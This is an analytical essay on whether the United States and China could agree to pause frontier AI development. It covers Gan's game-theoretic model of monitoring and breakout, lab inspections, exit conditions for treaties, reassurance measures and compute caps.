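Here *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the follower is 6 units behind, where one unit is a month of the leader's normal progress. It has been keeping pace by advancing 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The monthly gain from diffusion is therefore equal to about 13% of the gap. Once the leader halts, the follower slows as it gets closer, because it has less left to copy. After six months, when it would have caught up at its original speed, it is still 1.9 units behind and advancing only 0.45 units a month. The formula gives about 12 months for it to catch up.

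The 12 months are an input to Gan's model, not a result. Both that figure and the six-month gap come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make both figures true. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

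The evidence for an American lead of about six months is fairly good. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

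The 81% is much less certain. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would be about 13 months ahead without distillation, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. So copying matters a great deal, but Gan's follower seems too weak at doing its own research. At the same level of capability, it works at 13% of the leader's speed, which in the model is the speed of a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

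China has more than that. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so China has about 6% as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China would move at about 25% of the American speed. Gan also tests a follower at 27%, which catches a halted leader in about nine months instead of 12.

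### The price of catching a cheat

Gan gives each country's survival a value of 1 and complete strategic control a value of 4. If both countries pause or both advance, each holds half of that control, worth 2. A catastrophe would destroy all this value. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

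| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma would be easier to solve.

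Under monitoring, if inspectors find a country's secret work in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both return to a race worth 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth more than waiting. A country that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it fails, compared with 2.5 if it keeps to the pause. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%.

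How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time in which the other country can still answer a breakout. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, and that the window lasts *w* months. Deterrence then requires

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)]

With the payoffs above, ξ is 0.383. At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to catch the follower, so a detection rate of 0.032 a month is enough. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme.

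The burden of monitoring must also be small enough for both countries to accept. Gan subtracts 27 times *m* from each country's payoff to represent it. Before that deduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The 0.032 needed at the start is well below that limit and leaves each country with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

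Deterrence in this sense is a low standard, since an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from cooperation on monitoring, they would catch a breakout within 12 months only 49% of the time. The agreement works because a country that cheats has a lot to lose, so a government that had misjudged how much its rival valued winning would have little protection.

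### Why the agreement runs out of time

Neither country's models improve during the pause, but Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centres and that compute doubles every six months. Research speed therefore doubles every year, so a secret programme that began a year into the pause could do its own research twice as fast as one that began on the first day. In the simple example above, doubling the follower's own research from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, and doubling it again cuts it to about five, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

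Gan's full model gives similar results:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but they would cost so much that both countries would rather race. The turning point comes at month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.9 months.

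If monitoring costs half as much, the two countries can keep cooperating until month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, so after that date the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't agree even at the start. A government that needs two months to restart its programme has to subtract them from the window, which moves the last workable date to month 10.9. The date is the same if the restart is instant but compute doubles every three months.

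The speed of the follower's own research matters just as much. If the follower moves at 27% of the leader's speed, which seems closer to China's position, cooperation lasts only until month 8. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement with such a follower could begin.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be the further the better. In Gan's model, the answer depends on how long the pause has lasted, because a six-month lead gives a year of response time when the pause begins but less than six months two years later.

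The AI Futures Project had already warned that a long international pause would let compute not used to improve AI accumulate, which could set off a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Gan's result implies that this buildup could itself cause the collapse. A pause that also limited new chips would slow the buildup, but whichever country was building fastest would have to give up more.

Gan finds that another way to gain time is for both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more rewarding. If it cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

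### Would the follower really get half?

An equal share of control is hard to reconcile with a follower whose own research is worth 1.7% of the leader's compute. Most people would expect the leader to win a larger share if the race resumed. The table below gives the leader 65% of control and the follower 35%, and keeps all of Gan's other numbers. The calculation uses Gan's formulas but does not appear in the paper, and the 65–35 split is an illustration rather than an estimate.

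| | Either country at 50% | Follower at 35% | Leader at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2.5 | 1.96 | 3.04 |
| Breakout | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Race | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Waiting | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Findings per month needed to deter it at the start | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| Findings per month it will pay for | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.062 |

The deal fails on the first day because inspectors would need to produce about 0.055 findings a month to deter the follower, and the follower will pay for only about 0.049. With a smaller share, the follower gains less by complying, but a successful breakout would still win it everything. Deterring it therefore takes a 48% chance of discovery, compared with 32% before. The follower will also spend less on enforcing the agreement, because the agreement is worth less to it.

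Gan reports the same pattern. If the leader would hold 55% of control, the last workable date for an agreement falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it falls to month 2.9. If the follower would hold 55% instead, the date moves later, to month 25.7. The paper covers leader's shares only up to 60%, but under its formulas no agreement can start once the follower's share drops below about 38%.

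In another model, which doesn't assume equal odds, the weaker side is also the one more tempted to break a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes each state's chance of winning depend on the size of the lead. A state that races goes faster but runs a 15% risk of losing control of the superintelligence it builds. If the winner takes everything, the states are moderately unsure what building a superintelligence requires, and the odds are even, the paper's formulas imply that each state would keep to a joint pause if it thought losing control was at least 0.76 times as bad as winning would be good. At odds of 65 to 35, the leader's threshold falls to 0.23 and the follower's rises to 1.29. So over a wide range of beliefs about how bad losing control would be, the leader would keep to a joint pause and the follower would break it.

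Gan's section also shows that countries have more time to respond to each other when the gap in their capabilities is larger. But a bigger lead probably also makes the follower expect less from the agreement. Gan points out that these effects would work against each other but doesn't link them in the model. The main example avoids this tradeoff because the follower is slow to catch up but would still receive half.

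Export controls and better security at AI companies have this double effect. Halving diffusion would stretch the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. The follower that expects a 35% share needs a window of about 13.5 months, so an agreement with it could now start. But this assumes the follower still expects 35% after losing access to much of the leader's progress, and such controls are meant to lower that expectation.

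The best defence of equal shares is that China would still have its nuclear deterrent, so AI would not decide everything. But the deterrent would also make complete control less valuable, because it would limit what the winner could take. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, a breakout and cooperation would each be worth 1.6 at equal shares, and nobody would need to be deterred. Monitoring is therefore less necessary the more likely nuclear deterrence is to survive an AI race.

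The leader could try to win the follower's consent by paying the monitoring costs that the follower won't. In the 65–35 case, this would work only briefly. The two countries together gain 3.00 from cooperating and would have to spend 2.98 on monitoring, and shrinking response time would use up the remaining 0.02 in about a week. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last much longer, until about month 19.

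The leader could also promise the follower an equal share of control after a successful pause, while both still expected a 65–35 split if the race resumed. By Gan's formulas, that agreement could last until about month 16, and the leader would still do slightly better than by racing. But the leader would have to keep its promise after the pause, when it was still ahead and the follower had lost its best chance to break out. Monitoring compute would not solve this commitment problem.

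### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that the values of survival and control aren't based on evidence. The risks of catastrophe in the game are also assumptions, and they are much lower than those in the AI Futures Project's example, from which Gan took the speed of AI progress. In that example, a full-speed takeoff by the leader carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's simulation puts the chance at 80% when a rival is racing too.

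With these higher risks, agreement is harder at first. Racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than restart. The follower could work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing would be low enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, and the countries could then cooperate until month 10.4. But if the leader's full-speed takeoff carried only a 25% risk, the countries would gain so little from a pause that the agreement would expire within days.

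The dates also depend on what counts as losing. Gan treats a breakout as successful when the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and it has nobody to copy once it is in front. This follower therefore has little to gain from a breakout if only finishing first matters. Being overtaken would still harm the leader if the follower could use a temporary lead to disable the leader's computer systems or steal its research.

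The leader can cheat too. Gan keeps the time available to catch it at 12 months throughout the pause, although the leader's compute is also growing. If the leader's breakout instead becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the time available to catch the leader shrinks faster than the time available to catch the follower, and the last workable date moves to month 12.4.

Nobody knows whether real inspectors could produce 0.03 findings a month, or what that would cost. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for the claim that monitors could detect a hidden data centre with the power of 10,000 H100 chips. It also leaves open what should happen after a discovery. In Gan's model, a discovery triggers a restart, but Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. A false alarm could end an agreement that both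 sides were keeping. Even when all the model's conditions hold, both countries may still race, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

The model's most serious omission is the danger that inspectors will learn secrets. Its monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that governments may care more about what inspectors learn, and Gan notes that the model leaves this out. If admitting inspectors also exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, a third of what it gains from cooperating, the last workable date with equal shares would fall from month 18.9 to about month 6. If the secrets were worth a little over 0.6, neither country would sign.

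## What terms could bring both states to accept AI limits?

A state that is behind in AI has less reason to break a pause if it doesn't expect the leader to dominate it afterwards. The leader can promise not to do so, but it has to make that promise believable before anyone knows how powerful its AI will become. China would probably also want proof that American companies had stopped, a date for the limits to end, and something in return for staying behind.

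### Can the leader tie its own hands?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could assure rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival as countries. They want to discourage a preventive attack on the United States without requiring it to give up its lead in AI. But the promise would cover only survival, so China could believe it and still expect to lose disputes over trade or technology. It might therefore rule out an attack but still refuse a freeze.

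One approach is to send a costly signal, which makes a promise easier to believe because the sender gives something up or risks a penalty. Patell and Guest argue that money already spent would prove little. A US government that secretly meant to dominate China would also spend $100 billion on a gesture of goodwill, because the gesture would give it time to finish its AI. A penalty for breaking the promise is more convincing, but only if it outweighs everything the United States could gain by doing so. Voters and allies sometimes punish a president who breaks a promise. But American voters might not mind if the victim was a rival, and a dominant United States would need its allies less.

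A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden action impossible. Developers could try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country, whoever gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and China would have to confirm that no unrestricted model existed anywhere in the United States. Even a model that always refused might invent something useful to industry that the military could turn into a weapon.

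These commitments face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A $1 trillion loss would equal about 3% of a year's output for a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3% if the economy had grown tenfold. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change. A later president may have different intentions from the one who made the promise, and the same president may grow more ambitious once domination looks easy.

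One of the more practical proposals is a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. A president planning a sudden AI-enabled attack would have to hear objections first or openly break the law. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week, and an automated first strike might meet neither condition. Presidents have also read such laws narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities".

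A more ambitious measure would place many American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a country able to overpower China might also be able to retake the chips by force. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

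The case for early reassurance is stronger if rivals are unsure what AI can do. Suppose China's leaders think American domination would be 20 times as bad as a war to prevent it. They should then attack only if they put the chance of domination above 5%. If they see a 30% chance that AI can give one state such power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against them, the overall chance is 6%. Modest reassurance that lowered the last figure to 30% would bring the total down to 4.5%. But if they were certain that the United States would get this power, reassurance would have to lower that last figure from 40% to below 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why it might be wise to start reassuring Beijing early, while it still doubts that a decisive advantage is possible.

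### Inspectors inside the companies

China could not tell from reassurances about American intentions whether American companies were keeping to a limit. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose whole-lab inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies, and Chinese inspectors would work inside America's.

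The inspectors could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question employees, walk through data centres and use AI systems to search the files. Companies already collect much of this information, including logs of the jobs that staff run on their chips. An inspector could start with the jobs using the most computing power and check whether AI agents were designing their own successors. Inspectors could also measure how much a model improved in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model particular skills, and block its release if it had improved too much. The two governments could therefore restrict some kinds of research without stopping all of it or waiting for new monitoring technology.

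To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then check satellite images and electricity use. This search is the weaker part of the plan. Inspectors with so much access should notice a forbidden project inside a company they visit every day, but a government that wanted to cheat would put it elsewhere.

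Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades. Counting the warheads on a missile doesn't teach an inspector how to build better weapons, but an AI inspector may have to understand a training run to judge whether the rules allow it, and could then take the training method back to their own country.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks the risk of exposing American AI methods to China could be a serious barrier to an agreement. If Chinese officials helped decide whether an American company could take its next step, Washington would expect the company's methods to reach Beijing at once and speed up any secret Chinese project. The United States would be giving up its lead in algorithms as well as pausing, and Carlsmith expects its security agencies to resist.

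Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs and post breakthroughs on company-wide chat, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack networks. This is partly true, but the US government has not accepted the losses. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities of exploiting American AI models, and the administration promised a crackdown (O'Brien 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Distillation also reveals less than reading the code would. If American companies improve their security, letting inspectors in will become a larger concession.

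To allow inspections, China and the United States would each have to give a rival's inspectors access that neither has required companies to give independent evaluators at home. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but China's rules don't give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. American law doesn't require such access either.

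The AI Futures Project is less worried about leaks, at least once a deal is in place. Plan A would make all AI research public, so that inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal and companies would gain less from improving their models. This would remove much of the American lead in methods but not the lead in computing power. China might see that as part of what it gets in return for signing.

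### When should the limits end?

A trailing state that accepts a freeze will want to know how long it must stay behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how the United States, its NATO allies and China might end a cap on the computing power used to train AI. Finke examined earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that they mostly set out how a member can leave, not how to tell when the treaty has achieved its purpose.

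Finke judges possible exit conditions by four criteria. A good condition should accurately track whether AI has become safer to develop, be easy to verify, leave governments free to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties. The table gives the ratings for five conditions.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
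| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide to when the cap on AI should be raised, but experts may disagree about whether the research has succeeded. A fixed date avoids that dispute, though the danger may not have fallen by then. Finke combines the two in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

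A state could leave earlier on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly four months, so members would have time to respond.

The leader's margin affects which conditions the parties would choose. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months and argues that with a larger lead, the parties could give more weight to accuracy and less to verification and precedent, provided the leader cared most about reducing the danger. A leader far ahead has time to wait for a careful scientific judgement, even one that others dispute.

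The follower has reason to want a fixed end date instead, though Finke doesn't explore this. If the agreement lasts until experts call AI safe, cautious American experts could keep China in second place for decades. The further behind China is, the more it should value a fixed date. If the gap is small, the two states might agree more easily on a date or a clear technical test, since neither would lose much by being wrong.

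With a fixed end date, companies would also know when to be ready, and Finke warns that they could spend the last part of the agreement preparing to race. Five years may be too long anyway, since cooperation lasts only about 19 months in the main example of Gan's model. Shorter terms would help with that, but states would have to negotiate each renewal. Because every state must consent to an extension, whichever one expected to win a new race could demand concessions in return.

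### Should the leader slow down first?

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one state from restraint by several. A state that is ahead can "burn" its lead by using the time for safety research, or it can drop out of the race. Neither requires a treaty or foreign inspectors. But the first option can last only as long as the lead, and the second leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as before. Restraint by several states can last longer, but each has to know what the others are doing.

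The AI Futures Project wants the US to limit its own AI companies first and seek an international deal later. One proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would publish. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. Another would bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. The US could adopt either proposal without China's agreement, and auditors would gain experience that an international system would need.

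According to the AI Futures Project, American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. China might also follow with limits of its own out of concern for its safety. If China came close to overtaking the United States, Washington could lift the American limits. The group concedes that slowing down early might shrink the American lead. But American companies are poorly protected against foreign spies, so racing ahead could give China better models to steal.

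The Brussels Times commentary *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap". Such a slowdown could also weaken Washington's negotiating position. In the simple catch-up example, a leader that halts for six months keeps less than a third of its lead, though a milder slowdown would preserve more. Washington would also have given away the slowdown it might have traded for Chinese inspections. Its remaining leverage would be the threat to speed up again.

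Despite that drawback, slowing down first might make a deal more likely. Gan's agreement lasts much longer when the two countries expect equal shares of power than when the leader expects a larger share. A narrower gap could therefore make China more willing to sign, though it would give the United States less time to respond to a breakout. Choussat and Khoja think that if Washington slowed its own companies and then offered mutual inspections, China would have a strong incentive to accept. Their prediction assumes that AI has already caused serious instability, and it is less convincing otherwise.

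When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier," China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times. Amodei had combined the proposal with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, so Chinese officials had little reason to see it as restraint.

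Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But Salib argues that Washington must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. China could answer this coercion with pressure of its own, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals. A government that signed under pressure would also have a reason to cheat or leave once the pressure eased.

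Both states may need less persuading if they believe the danger is real. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A state that expects its rival to rush should rush too, but it may do better to hold back if it expects the rival to show restraint.

Whether a government should rush or hold back depends partly on how much it dislikes its rival. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country is worth 1, and mutual restraint leads to a world halfway in value between one's own leadership and the rival's. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth more as long as a world led by the rival is worth more than about 0.11. So a government should rush against a rival that is holding back only if it sees that rival's leadership as nearly as bad as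 extinction. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever its rival does.

### The cost of waiting

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if governments put off these choices until the danger is clearer, they may no longer be able to enforce a limit. The limit in question is a cap on training like the one in the draft treaty from MIRI, where Barnett works.

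Such a cap works only if governments can find most of the chips. A few companies make almost all advanced AI chips today, and most of the chips sit in large data centres. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading them more widely, and states that expect a ban may stockpile them in secret. Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, that requirement would fall a hundredfold in 13 months to a little over four years, so a cap that seemed strict when governments signed it could soon allow dangerous models.

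Governments could also wait until someone has trained a model too dangerous to use, but inspectors would then have to watch the chips that run AI systems as well as those that train them, which is a much larger job. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. Even if the developer promised to delete the dangerous model, a rival could not confirm that every copy was gone.

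Barnett thinks some of these changes are easier to undo than others. Governments that refuse inspections can later accept them, and they can track down scattered chips, though with difficulty. But they can hardly make researchers forget a better algorithm, or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a pause could last for decades. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

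These arguments favour early preparation more clearly than an early ban. Barnett admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, and may do so only when they see a catastrophe coming. An agreement could therefore become easier to reach but harder to enforce. In the meantime, Barnett recommends relatively cheap steps, such as putting location trackers in new chips and sharing information about large data centres. Barnett also wants governments to use export controls on chip-making equipment to keep production in few hands, which China would find harder to accept because it would remain dependent on others.

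### What could the leader offer in return?

The United States could try offering China benefits in return for staying behind, as it has offset inequality in earlier arms deals. Some prominent Americans have proposed sharing the benefits of AI, but only from a position of strength. Carlsmith describes a 2024 proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies to secure military superiority through AI, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

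China would receive the benefits of both offers after it had lost most of its power to enforce them. It would have more reason to trust benefits that began when the limits did and continued month by month, such as access to American models for medicine and industry. Each country could then stop cooperating if the other cheated. But Washington could cut off access overnight, and China might need years to build a replacement.

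Chips would be harder to take back, but offering them is risky because, as in Gan's model, a follower with more computing power can break out of the limits faster. Keeping the chips in a third country, as Patell and Guest suggest for American chips, might reduce that risk. Chinese companies could use them remotely while the host country checked what they were running.

There is little sign that Washington would offer even this. During the September 2026 summit, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that American negotiators had taken national security export controls "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). A week earlier, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that chips already licensed for China were still not being delivered. In a speech to the UN General Assembly that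 month, Trump also rejected calls for international cooperation on AI, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*.

China did not publicly ask for relief from export controls at the summit either. Its foreign ministry listed eight results, including the new AI dialogue, and did not mention the controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that Beijing had grown more confident in its own chip industry. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. China's leading laboratories still complain of having too few chips, so relief would have some value to Beijing now, but probably less each year.
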